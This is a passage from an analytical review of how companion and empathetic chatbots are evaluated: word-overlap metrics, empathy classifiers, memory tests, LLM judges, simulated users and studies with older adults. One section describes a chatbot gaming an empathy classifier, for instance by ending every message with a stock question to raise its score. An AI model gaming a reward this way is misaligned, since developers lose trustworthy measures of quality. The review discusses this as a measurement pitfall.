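Habits have changed slowly since then. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics, and BLEU was still the most frequent one in work on dialogue. The researchers call this "metric inertia" and partly blame datasets that supply a single correct answer, which make it easiest to report a score comparing a reply with that answer. In 50 papers they checked by hand, at most 36% of metric mentions stated which quality the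 metric was supposed to measure.

Older word-overlap scores such as BLEU are still useful for comparing a new system with published results, and they give the same result every time. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, cite evidence that these scores can identify poor systems but do not separate medium from good ones well. They also work better on whole systems than on single sentences. Because they are best at identifying poor systems, they were more useful in 2016, when many chatbots wrote nonsense, than they are now for choosing between two fluent companions.

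Scores based on meaning are generally better, though they also have faults. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) compared metrics on four datasets, including one from health-coaching sessions, and found that such scores tracked quality more accurately than BLEU. However, their programs were given the content and only had to word it, so there were far fewer good answers than in a chat about a husband's death. Oliva and colleagues warn that these scores can treat a sentence and its negation as similar. For example, a score might rate "You don't have to get over it" as close to "You have to get over it".

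Developers of recent empathetic chatbots disagree about how much weight to give these scores. *ES4R* (2026), which describes a speech system, uses Distinct-n, BERTScore and BLEU as its primary automatic metrics, alongside human ratings. *EmoStance* (2026) takes a much more defensible position. It reports mostly the same scores but treats them as diagnostics, and states that similarity to a reference doesn't establish empathy.

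### Emotion and empathy classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns to assign labels from examples that people have labelled. An emotion classifier might label a message as sad or proud. In the EmpDG comparison, emotion accuracy is the share of conversations in which the system correctly identified the speaker's emotion from 32 possibilities. An accuracy of 34% is well above the 3% expected from guessing, but a chatbot can recognise grief and still respond to it badly. MoEL had the lowest accuracy of the three systems that predicted emotions but the second-best rating for empathy.

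An empathy classifier labels the reply directly, so it needs no reference reply. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) uses classifiers for EPITOME's three parts of empathy: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. These measure empathy more closely than BLEU does, but they have the same gaps as EPITOME. They would probably label "You must miss the tea in the mornings" as an interpretation because it has the form of one. They also have no label for dismissiveness.

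Developers can also train a chatbot to score well on a classifier. Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 system that rewrote supporters' replies and was trained with rewards for increased empathy. If the same classifier supplies both the rewards and the final score, a high score may show only that the system has learned which phrases the classifier rates highly. For example, a chatbot could raise its exploration score just by ending every message with "How did that make you feel?" A separate group of human raters could catch this.

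### How 75% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.22

The best recent case for automatic scores comes from *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of spoken dialogue. It gave a speech chatbot instructions for responding to the user's emotion, for example by calming someone angry or sharing someone's joy. Raters listened to a conversation and chose the more empathetic of two replies from the same chatbot, one produced with these instructions and one with a simpler prompt.

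The researchers then checked three new scores against the raters' choices. EmoBERT is BERTScore restricted to words from a list of emotional vocabulary. EmpBERT keeps all the words but replaces BERT with a model trained to recognise emotions in conversation. The Empathy-Concern Index uses a word list with two weights per word, one for concern about others and one for the speaker's own distress. The index averages the difference between the two weights across the reply and deducts points for repetition, excessive length and more empathy than the situation calls for.

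| Score | Chose the same reply as the rater | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| EmoBERT | 75.5% | 0.22 |
| EmpBERT | 75.0% | 0.13 |
| Empathy-Concern Index | 68.5% | 0.04 |

The first column shows only which reply scored higher, while the second also reflects by how much. A high tau would mean that the new instructions had a bigger lead on the score in pairs where the rater preferred them than in those where the rater preferred the simpler prompt.

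The columns can differ this much because raters usually preferred the reply with the new instructions, choosing it about 81% of the time on average across five chatbots and two datasets. If raters prefer that reply in 80% of pairs and a score also ranks it higher in 80%, but the two are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, with a correlation of zero. The Empathy-Concern Index had almost exactly this level of agreement and correlation.

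Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. On the same assumption, EmoBERT's kappa would be (0.755 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.23. If the 81% preference also held in the pairs used for this check, a program that always picked the new instructions would have matched the raters more often than EmoBERT did. The GPT-4o classifier in SENSE-7 had a similar problem with its baseline.

The correlation of 0.22 is still better than it looks, because each rater chose between two replies, which makes many of the comparisons behind tau ties. With choices split 80 to 20, even a perfect automatic score could reach a tau of only about 0.57. EmoBERT's result means that, given one pair of replies where the rater preferred the new instructions and one where the rater didn't, the new instructions would have the bigger EmoBERT lead in the first pair about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

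EmoBERT therefore detects something that listeners care about. It could help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot over thousands of replies, but it is too unreliable to judge a single reply. Some of the choices were also easy. In one published pair, one reply began "I'm not sure, I wasn't there", and the other said sorry and asked what had happened.

The reference replies are another reason for caution. The recordings came from acted scenes and from the sitcom *Friends*, whose characters are often unkind to one another, so Jin and colleagues had a language model write more empathetic references. Raters preferred these to the original lines at least 84% of the time. Still, EmoBERT partly measures how closely a chatbot's emotional vocabulary matches another model's, and someone who comforts people with dry jokes would score badly.

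### Planting facts and testing recall

To test whether a chatbot remembers its user, researchers typically write or generate a long series of conversations with facts planted at known points. They give the series to the chatbot, ask questions about those facts and count the correct answers.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LoCoMo as one of the two most widely used public tests of this kind. It has 1,540 questions in four categories. Some questions need one fact, such as which day Tom cooked. Others require combining facts from distant sessions or working out when things happened, such as whether the widow tried the coffee morning before or after Joan moved away. A language model usually marks the answers. *AgentMemBench* (2026) adds that the conversations span about 30 sessions and that each answer is linked to the session containing the evidence. A developer can therefore tell whether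 the chatbot failed to find the right passage or found it and misread it.

The format of a memory test affects its difficulty. *DiaLong* (2026) shows the model a list of candidate facts after the dialogue, which makes the task closer to recognition than to recall. *UTILMEM* (2026) makes the task harder by adding whole conversations that share words with the right one but are irrelevant to the request. It also notes that most existing tests emphasise recalling single facts.

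Models do worse on tests that require more than recall. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these tests. In CUPID, a user's preference applies in only one setting, and at least half of the earlier settings that each model picked as relevant were wrong. In HorizonBench, users change their minds, and all 25 models too often chose the old preference. In ANCHOR, which tests companions specifically, recall of the user's state was close to chance.

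### Whether the memory was wanted

A correct answer to a memory question doesn't show that a chatbot would use the memory well, because the question already specifies which memory to retrieve. A chatbot gets full marks if it answers "He cooked" when asked what Tom did on Sundays. But the same chatbot might upset Tom's widow by bringing up his cooking while she is happily describing her granddaughter's exam results.

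Some newer tests don't ask the chatbot directly what it remembers. *MemUse* (2026) takes 72 moments from conversations in which something the user had said earlier was relevant, and checks whether the chatbot's ordinary reply shows that it remembers. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) has 310 such probes alongside 511 direct questions. A reply can pass without mentioning the past, for example by keeping the distance that a user once requested. Generic sympathy fails, as does repeating words from the user's latest message. This is a much better definition of personalisation than answering direct questions, since considerate friends often show that they remember something by not bringing it up.

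Each of those probes still has a relevant memory to use, unlike most real messages. Behnam and colleagues collected ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totalling 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample of 1,169 test items, only 40 (3.4%) needed anything from outside the current thread. When a message did depend on an earlier one, it was typically 2,157 messages back.

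These proportions make an overall average almost useless as a measure of memory, because a high score can hide near-total failure on older messages. A system that looked only at the most recent messages found what it needed 95.9% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time when the relevant message was far back.

Behnam and colleagues also tested for unnecessary recall, using 434 messages that opened a new session and needed nothing from the past. Programs for detecting when the past mattered barely beat chance on real messages. When the researchers labelled the same earlier messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models mentioned the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it. A developer who adds a memory feature may therefore get a chatbot that brings up the past too often, and a test made up only of recall questions would show no harm or even an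 improvement.

The 3.4% figure comes from only ten people, two of whom wrote or received 73% of the messages. Language models produced the labels, which people then audited. More importantly, the labels record whether a good reply needed the past, and a remark can be welcome even when it isn't needed. If the widow mentions that she has a chicken in the oven, no reply needs to include Tom. She might be touched that the chatbot asked whether it was his recipe, or the question might remind her of him on the first Sunday she had nearly finished cooking without thinking about him.

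## Language models as judges and as simulated users

In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) produced 28,000 rated conversations, using one language model to play the user and three others as judges. With this method, researchers can test every version of a chatbot with the same simulated users. But because no people take part, researchers need to check separately that the simulated users behave like real ones and that the judges' scores match what people think.

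### From a persona to a ranking

CompanionBench has 500 personas, or descriptions of imaginary users, each in a Chinese and an English version. One describes a woman who is getting married next year and is "kind of terrified of marriage". It lists what she might reveal at three depths: a sensible account of why she chose her fiancé, then her belief that the burdens of having children fall unfairly on women, and finally her fear of losing control of her life. It also specifies that she will close up if she is told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. The tested chatbot sees only her age, her gender and a summary of earlier conversations.

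Another language model plays the woman, following rules that Liu and colleagues call a disclosure gate. In their examples, if the chatbot says she has a lot to carry so close to the wedding, she reveals no more than before. If it says that marriage must look to her like giving up her own say, she opens up about losing control. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart", promises that the couple will be very happy and suggests talking to her fiancé, but she answers "mm" and becomes more guarded. A chatbot that responds badly faces a more guarded user until it regains her trust.

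After 20 turns, three LLM judges (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1) score the conversation from 1 to 10 on ten capabilities. Some are familiar, such as recognising emotions and keeping continuity with earlier sessions. Others are rare in such tests, such as "holding ambiguity" (staying with someone's uncertainty without rushing to fix it) and "calibrated challenge" (disagreeing kindly when agreement would be flattery). The judges also flag 18 kinds of fault, including empty encouragement and promising too much.

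A second measure tracks the gate. DeepSeek labels each of the chatbot's replies as advancing, neutral or violating, and a program uses the labels to calculate how deeply the user confided and whether the chatbot had earned that disclosure. Liu and colleagues call this measure deterministic, which is true of the program, but the labels are one model's judgements.

Liu and colleagues combine the judges' scores into one figure for each of 28 chatbots. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 scored highest in English, but their scores were too close to rank them against each other. Even the best chatbots were relatively weak at challenging users and helping them regulate their emotions. No chatbot got users to confide at the deepest level. On a scale where 1 is the middle layer and 2 is the core, the deepest level users reached averaged between 0.96 and 1.43, depending on the chatbot.

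Three of the chatbots were designed for role-play, and in English they came 24th, 26th and 28th. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark measures skill in relationships rather than just immersion in a character. It could equally mean that the judges, which are general-purpose assistants, give higher scores to replies that sound like an assistant's. Human ratings could help settle the question, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have none. They do show that the rankings are consistent when the judges score everything a second time, with a correlation between the two rankings of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English.

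### Four benchmarks compared

*Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduced ECBench, in which two models talk to each other as friends or as a couple. One opens with a problem, such as a failed exam or a partner who games until 3 a.m., and the other responds. The first model then rates how understood, safe and satisfied it felt, and whether it would continue. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, rate seven further qualities. Some of the tested models had instructions to imitate an attachment style, psychologists' term for how people behave in close relationships. For example, a "dismissing" partner keeps others at a distance, and a "preoccupied" one is anxious for acceptance.

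*MoodBench 1.0* (Jing, Hou and colleagues, 2025) and *H2HTALK* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) are benchmarks with no simulated user.

| | CompanionBench | ECBench | MoodBench 1.0 | H2HTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tested model does | Talks to a trained simulated user for 20 turns | Talks to another model for 8 to 20 turns | Mostly answers multiple-choice questions | Writes replies, memories and daily plans for 4,650 set scenarios |
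| What is scored | Ten capabilities, and how far the user confided | 11 qualities, from feeling understood to finding a solution | Safety, language, emotional skills, memory and personalisation | Mostly similarity to a reference answer |
| Who or what scores | Three LLM judges | The model playing the user, and two LLM judges | Mostly answer keys | Formulas, plus GPT-4o for some plans |
| Language | Chinese and English | English | Mostly English and Chinese | Not stated |
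| Human check on the scores | None | Four people rated 192 conversations | None, only a survey of users' needs | People review low scores, but no agreement figure |
| Older users | Source data skewed towards young women | Speakers have no set age | Survey covered ages 18 to 55 | No ages reported |

MoodBench tests empathetic responses by having the model choose an answer from a list, which is easier than writing a good reply and much easier than keeping up a good conversation. The benchmark's companionship score, which makes up 30% of the total, comes from just three datasets. Under the published weights, a test of recalling the order of passages from books counts for 16.5% of the total, while a test of recalling long conversations counts for only 4.5%.

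Jing and colleagues report that MoodBench has a "high correlation with human evaluation", but they did not have people rate the models' answers. They asked 128 people what they wanted from companions, and the respondents complained about memory and personalisation, where the models also scored poorly. This overlap is a reason to test memory, but it does not show that people would prefer the models MoodBench ranks highest. Two models failed a safety threshold, and the scores of the other 28 fell within a range of only 7.14 points out of 100.

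H2HTalk relies mainly on older automatic scores. For most tasks, Wang and colleagues average seven scores: four versions of BLEU, two versions of ROUGE, which is similar, and one measure of similarity in meaning. In some tasks where the companion plans its own imaginary day, a rating from GPT-4o makes up 40% of the score.

One of Wang and colleagues' own experiments shows the danger of relying only on automatic scores. They compared a companion with and without a set of rules on boundaries and safety, using 150 interactions in high-risk situations. Removing the rules lowered BLEU-4 only from 32.7 to 31.5 and similarity of meaning from 91.4% to 90.6%, but harmful responses rose from 0.7% to 7.1%.

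None of the four benchmarks is designed to represent older people. CompanionBench's 17 topics include grief, chronic loneliness and health, so older users could well appear. But Liu and colleagues balanced the personas for gender, attachment style and other characteristics, not for age.

### ECBench's judges against four people

Of the four benchmarks, only ECBench has a published comparison of its LLM judges' scores with human ratings. Three graduate students and one undergraduate rated 32 conversations for each of six models, 192 in all. They scored the same seven qualities as the LLM judges, on a scale from 1 to 5.

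| Model, and the style it was told to adopt | People's average | Judges' average | People's order | Judges' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.11 | 4.47 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.95 | 4.11 | 2 | 4= |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preoccupied | 3.93 | 4.63 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fearful | 3.91 | 4.11 | 4 | 4= |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, secure | 3.76 | 4.32 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dismissing | 3.39 | 3.04 | 6 | 6 |

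The language-model judges scored five of the chatbots higher than the human raters did, and the worst one lower. The judges' average scores spanned 1.59 points and the human raters' spanned 0.72, so differences between chatbots were about twice as large in the judges' scores.

One of the biggest gaps was on engagement, where the judges gave Gemini 4.93 and the people gave it 4.14. ECBench rates engagement only for the speaker who brings the problem, so these scores come from 14 conversations in which Gemini played the user, and they don't measure Gemini as a companion. On emotional support, the judges gave Gemini 4.15 and the people gave it 3.91, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The judges gave the preoccupied DeepSeek 4.77 for support and the people gave it 3.59, though these scores come from only 11 conversations.

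Zhou and colleagues conclude that people and language-model judges agreed on the main trend, rating Gemini highly and the dismissing DeepSeek lowest. They report a correlation of 0.545 between the two rankings. Nearly all of it comes from the dismissing DeepSeek, which was instructed to be distant and which almost everyone ranked last. Without that model, the correlation for the other five falls to about 0.1. The judges could identify a cold companion but were little help in choosing between the warmer ones, which is the choice most developers face.

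Averaging the four people's results also hides a split between them. In the published rankings, three of them put the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89. The fourth person's order was almost unrelated to theirs. The two judges' orders correlated with the fourth person's at 0.89 and 0.94, but with the other three people's at only 0.14 to 0.37. These figures are rough because there were only six models, but they show that a judge can closely reproduce one person's taste and still be a poor guide to most people's. The judges' close agreement with each other (0.94) doesn't show that they represent most people's views, since both sets of rankings may match the same minority taste.

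### A success and a failure

LLM judges did much better in Kumar and colleagues' 2026 study, in which 968 people practised comforting an AI partner who described a personal or workplace trouble. A language model scored the conversations on the six Lend an Ear questions. The total, which could range from −12 to 12, was the sum of the marks for the three good qualities minus the sum for the three faults. A model also compared conversations in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points.

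Another 150 people then read pairs drawn from 150 of the conversations and chose the more empathic one in each pair. The ranking from their choices correlated at 0.85 with the Elo ratings from the judge's pairwise choices and at 0.75 with the judge's rubric totals. The correlation with the Elo ratings may be higher because the people and the judge were both comparing pairs.

How well the judge's scores predicted people's choice between two conversations depended on the gap between the scores. When the total scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. A curve fitted to all the choices gives lower figures of 65% for five points and 79% for ten, so the observed percentages may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy.

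The correlation of 0.85 is also partly due to how the conversations were sampled. For each of five scenarios, Kumar and colleagues took three conversations from each tenth of the judge's ratings, so the sample included both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated conversations. Obviously bad examples make agreement easier, as with the cold DeepSeek in ECBench. The study was also about how well people comfort an AI, so it is only indirect evidence about judging companion chatbots.

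The model judge failed in *EmplifAI*, a study from Japan (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026). Several models wrote short dialogues between a supporter and a patient with a chronic illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 100 dialogues from each model from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue. The table gives the average ratings for two of the qualities, and the range of correlations between the judge's ratings and the crowdworkers' across all seven, wherever one could be calculated.

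| Model | General empathy: judge / people | Sense of security: judge / people | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 / 4.03 | 5.00 / 3.87 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| DeepSeek (32B, distilled) | 4.25 / 4.04 | 4.27 / 3.99 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 / 3.27 | 2.60 / 2.99 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 / 3.16 | 2.20 / 2.82 | 0.39 to 0.57 |

The judge's scores predicted reasonably well which dialogues people would like for three of the four models, but had almost no predictive value for GPT-o3-pro. On three qualities the judge gave all 100 dialogues a 5, so no correlation could be calculated. The average score for empathy with the patient's specific emotion was 4.99. If the judge used whole numbers, 99 dialogues got a 5 and one got a 4, so the published correlation of 0.16 depends entirely on that one dialogue.

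The judge's scores show the same ceiling effect. Unlike the judge, people saw differences between GPT-o3-pro's dialogues, and they rated the model slightly below DeepSeek on security and harmlessness and practically equal to it on general empathy. Someone relying on the judge would have concluded that GPT-o3-pro was well ahead on all three.

### Why rankings can survive when scores fail

A judge that is equally generous to every chatbot, like the generous crowdworkers, keeps the chatbots in the same order but makes a pass mark misleading. Suppose people would give three chatbots average scores of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and a judge adds 1.0 to each. A developer who releases any chatbot that scores at least 4.0 will release all three, though none would have passed on people's scores. If the judge adds 2.0 instead, all three reach the top of the five-point scale, so the order is lost too.

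CompanionBench shows the same pattern across languages. The scores of 22 of the 28 chatbots differed significantly between Chinese and English, yet the two rankings correlated at 0.951. Liu and colleagues therefore say that the results can be used to rank chatbots, but that absolute scores can't be compared between languages. A chatbot that scores 7.6 in English and 7.3 in Chinese is not necessarily a worse companion in Chinese.

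Averaging also makes rankings more reliable. If a judge's score for one conversation is typically off by one point in a random direction, its average over 500 conversations will typically be off by only 1/√500, or about 0.04. But if the judge scores one chatbot 0.3 points too high every time because of its style, that chatbot's average will still be 0.3 points too high after 50,000 conversations. A ranking is therefore reliable only if the judge's biases affect all the chatbots about equally, or if the real differences between the chatbots are much larger than the effect of those biases.

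### Family, polish and length

Judges tend to give higher scores to models made by the same company. Liu and colleagues estimate the advantage at 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese. Excluding a judge when its own family is being tested avoids this bias but distorts the ranking in a different way if some judges are stricter than others. If the Claude judge gives 7 where the other two judges give 8, a chatbot from an unrelated company averages 7.67. An equally good Claude chatbot, scored only by the other two, averages 8.00 and ranks higher.

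Liu and colleagues instead keep all the scores and estimate each judge's leniency from all 28 chatbots:

score = quality of the chatbot + leniency of the judge + error

If all three judges score every chatbot, the estimate of quality is the average of their scores. This treats all the chatbots the same way, but it only reduces one judge's favouritism to a third, so a bonus of 0.21 still adds 0.07. The top three chatbots in English are 0.03 points apart and all come from families with a judge on the panel, so favouritism could easily affect their order. It can't explain the whole ranking, because GLM-5, the best chatbot without a related judge, is 0.29 points behind first place.

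ECBench shows no sign of this bias. In the human check, GPT-5 gave all six models higher scores than Claude did, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, but the gap was no larger for the two GPT models than for the others. With so few models, a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

Model judges' preference for polished replies may be a bigger problem for companion chatbots. She and colleagues looked at the dialogues where Gemini and the crowdworkers disagreed most. GPT-o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and constructive, and Gemini emphasised those qualities when asked to explain its marks. The crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's distress first. In one case, GPT-o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it was not too late to correct it. A patient who is already ashamed of missing her medication may hear that as one more thing she ought to be doing.

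She and colleagues suggest that Gemini was too weak to judge GPT-o3-pro, and advise using judges that can outperform the models they assess. Stronger judges may help, but they aren't enough. ECBench's judges were far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet they placed its "secure" version third of six, while people placed it fifth. Recognising what will comfort someone is also a different skill from writing well. In Kumar and colleagues' earlier comparison with experts, language models were good at spotting questions and advice but poor at spotting dismissive replies, which can be polite.

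Length can also bias judges. In one study, researchers set no length limit, and language models wrote longer replies than the crowdworkers had written for the dataset. The researchers cite earlier work in which length affected evaluations regardless of content, and warn that comparisons with human dialogues should allow for this. A developer can check for this bias by comparing scores only among replies of similar length. If a chatbot's lead then disappears, it was probably due to length.

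### How simulated users differ from real ones

Even a good judge model is of little use if the simulated conversations it rates are unrealistic. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in pilot tests, simulated users given only a persona behaved unrealistically. Some became hostile immediately, and others stayed emotionally flat throughout. The study stress-tested chatbots with users who justify unethical behaviour, so it does not show how a simulated lonely person would behave. However, a companion benchmark that relies on a persona alone could have the same problem.

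Deng and colleagues made the simulated user's emotions change more gradually by tying them to how much of the conversation has passed. The user is tentative in the first fifth, openly frustrated by the middle, and weary and morally disengaged at the end. Because the emotional target depends on nothing else, the instructions still require frustration at the halfway point, however well the chatbot has calmed the user. This suits a stress test, and Deng and colleagues say theirs was not meant to replicate real users fully. The same schedule would be unfair to a companion chatbot whose main job is to help people feel better.

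CompanionBench's gate avoids this problem by making the simulated user respond to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues also trained their simulator on hundreds of thousands of messages from real users. Training improved its predictions of messages from people outside the training data, lowering perplexity from 40.6 to 17.4. Before training, the simulated user confided almost as much after bad treatment as after good. Training increased the difference from 0.20 to 0.66 on the researchers' measure.

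However, only 2.28% of real users' messages showed the earned disclosure that the benchmark is built around, so Liu and colleagues added synthetic conversations to teach it to the simulator. The simulator's wording comes largely from real people, but the psychological theories behind the gate mostly determine when it opens up or withdraws. A chatbot that scores well has earned trust according to those theories. Researchers have not yet tested whether a real bride-to-be would open up at the same moment.

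Simulated users can also seem realistic to people even when software can detect that their text is AI-written. In Kumar and colleagues' practice study, 91% of participants found their AI partner's troubles "quite a bit" or "very much" realistic. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged all the sampled text from the AI partners as machine-written, compared with about 10% of the text from participants.

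Kumar and colleagues also had four language models take the participants' place as supporters, and measured how much each message differed from the most similar one by another supporter. The average difference was 0.18 to 0.20 for the models and 0.44 for randomly chosen human conversations. The models were giving support in an exercise meant to train people, but similarity among simulated users would also matter in a benchmark. If 500 simulated users express loneliness in much the same way, a chatbot has to learn only one way of responding to it.

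Simulated users usually can't leave a conversation when they are bored, as real users can. CompanionBench conversations always last 20 turns. In ECBench a speaker can ask to stop, but the request has no effect before turn eight. For nine of the ten models that ECBench compared as companions, the first request came before turn eight on average, so many of the rated conversations continued after one speaker had asked to end them.

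Zhou and colleagues also had two graduate students chat with eight of the models, for 32 conversations in total, and answer the same four questions as the simulated users. The two groups ranked the models in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of about 0.75. Averaged over the eight models, the students and the simulated users gave similar ratings for how safe they felt (3.59 and 3.45), but the students were much less willing to continue (2.72 against 3.76). The gap in willingness was wider for the ordinary version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the students rated 2.00 and the simulated users 4.04. Two students and four conversations per model are far too few to settle the size of the gap.

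## Older adults as raters: experiments and surveys

The students who checked ECBench's judges and simulated users were probably decades younger than the intended users of many companion chatbots. Several research groups have asked older adults to rate the chatbots. Most of these studies were short and small, so it matters how large a difference had to be for each study to detect it.

### Two studies of Ami Chat

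Ami Chat is a voice chatbot that Yow Wei Quin's laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for older people. It has large buttons, and its cartoon avatar, a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, answers in short, colloquial phrases. In *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) had 32 people aged 66 to 85 talk to it for about 20 minutes and then fill in questionnaires. One measured closeness, meaning how much the conversation resembled one with a friend.

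The table lists the statistically significant results. Each coefficient shows how strongly a factor was associated with the outcome after adjusting for the other factors in the analysis.

| Outcome | Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Sociability | 0.81 |
| Closeness | Agency | −0.78 |
| Closeness | Perceived empathy | 0.76 |
| Closeness | Health | 0.48 |
| Attitude to Ami Chat | Perceived empathy | 1.39 |
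| Intention to use | Closeness | 1.30 |
| Intention to use | Human-likeness | −0.65 |

Sou and colleagues don't specify whether "sociability" was the chatbot's or the user's. They probably meant the chatbot's, because "sociability" and "agency" are also subscales of the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, a questionnaire on how people perceive robots. In that case, a developer could try to make the chatbot feel closer by making it more sociable. If they measured the user's sociability, the result may mean only that sociable people feel close to anything that talks.

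The coefficients are also imprecise because the study had 32 participants. The coefficient linking perceived empathy to closeness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.25, so the study can't show whether empathy or sociability matters more.

The second study had 140 participants aged 60 to 89. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, Yow's team started with the Senior Technology Acceptance Model, which uses factors such as ease of use and health to predict whether older people will adopt a technology. These factors explained 26% of the variation in participants' intention to use the chatbot. Three relational measures, closeness, human-likeness and authenticity (how genuine and responsive the chatbot seemed), explained a further 27%.

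The relational measures explained a further 27%, so a standard acceptance questionnaire misses a good deal of what goes with wanting a companion. Some of that 27% may reflect mood, since people rated the conversation and their intentions in the same sitting. The similar percentages don't mean that relationships matter as much as usability, because the analysis credited the standard factors with anything that both sets of measures could explain. Someone who finds Ami Chat easy to use, for instance, probably also has a closer conversation with it. The relational measures' share would probably have been larger if the team had started with them.

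Health had different effects in the two studies. In the first, healthier people felt closer to Ami Chat, if higher scores meant better health. In the second, people who rated their health less positively were keener to use it, a pattern linked mainly to difficulty concentrating and lower satisfaction with life. Both findings could be right, because a conversation may go more smoothly for healthy people even if unwell people welcome it more.

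### Why human-likeness counted against the chatbot

In the second study, after the researchers controlled for how close people felt to Ami Chat, those who saw it as more human-like were less willing to use it, on average. They were not necessarily less willing overall, because they may also have felt closer to it, and people who felt closer tended to be more willing.

With two overlapping factors, the arithmetic is simple. Let h be the correlation between human-likeness and intention, c the correlation between closeness and intention, and o the correlation between human-likeness and closeness. Then:

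coefficient for human-likeness = (h − c × o) / (1 − o²)

If h is 0.4, c is 0.7 and o is 0.8, the coefficient for human-likeness is (0.4 − 0.56) / 0.36 ≈ −0.44, even though people who found the chatbot more human-like were generally more willing to use it. The same calculation for closeness gives 1.06.

The first Ami Chat study reported a coefficient of 1.30 for closeness, and a coefficient above 1 is a sign that factors overlap. If the coefficient is standardised, and closeness and human-likeness were the only two factors in the analysis, they must have correlated at 0.66 or more, because with a weaker correlation they would have explained more than 100% of the variation. Human-likeness alone would then have correlated *positively* with intention, at 0.2 or more.

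Making a companion less human-like could therefore make people less willing to use it. Suppose a plainer avatar in the example above lowers human-likeness by one standard deviation and closeness by 0.8. If the coefficients reflect causes, the drop in human-likeness raises intention by 0.44 and the drop in closeness lowers it by 0.84, for a net loss of 0.4.

Asian Scientist Magazine's headline, *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026), goes further than the evidence, because participants tried only one chatbot rather than choosing between two. Yow suggests that users may welcome a machine that is good at conversation but dislike one that passes itself off as human. That is plausible, but human-likeness includes more than pretending to be human. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Smit, 2026) divides it into appearance, capacities such as thinking and feeling, and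 personality, which includes warmth. Controlling for closeness may remove most of the warmth from human-likeness and leave the less appealing parts, such as seeming to have desires.

Human-likeness may make little difference when studied without this adjustment. *Why should I use social chatbots?* reports no correlation between human-likeness and intention to use social chatbots among people who mostly had no experience of them. A better test would randomly assign people to versions of Ami Chat that differ only in how human they seem.

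### Three conversations with a robot

Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) compared versions of TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*. At a campus of the Politecnico di Milano, 18 people with an average age of 76 and 18 with an average age of 22 each had three five-minute conversations with the robot.

In one conversation, the robot followed a script and said its next line whatever the person had said. Each line began with a vague phrase such as "I see" and ended with a question. In another, GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. In the third, GPT-3.5 also had a profile of the person's age range, gender, education, work, interests and personality test results. Participants had the conversations in random order and, after each one, rated 25 statements adapted from the Almere model.

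Average ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions or between the age groups, but the effect of the version differed by age (p = 0.005). Younger people tended to find the script less sociable, adaptive and useful than the other versions, while older people did not. But when Pozzi and colleagues compared the versions in pairs within each age group, they found no significant differences, including between GPT-3.5 with and without the profile.

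The study had little chance of detecting a moderate difference. Pozzi and colleagues made many comparisons, so they required a p-value below about 0.0015 for each. With 18 participants, the average difference between two versions would need to be about 1.1 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold, or about 0.7 times at the usual threshold of 0.05. Personal information may therefore have helped noticeably without the study detecting it.

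Five minutes is also too short to test personalisation well. Participants had just given the researchers their details on a form, so a robot that mentioned gardening was only repeating what they had written. The robot in *What Do Older Adults Want?* recalls earlier conversations over several sessions, so people can rate something closer to memory.

It is more surprising that the older participants didn't rate the scripted robot clearly lower than the GPT-3.5 version, since the script ignored everything they said. Perhaps saying "I see" and asking a new question can pass for polite conversation for a few minutes. Technical problems may also have hidden the difference. Eight of the 18 older participants said the robot's speech was sometimes hard to understand, and the robot took an average of 9.7 seconds to reply with the script and about 13 with GPT-3.5. Thirteen seconds is a long wait, even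 though older adults preferred delayed replies to instant ones in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*.

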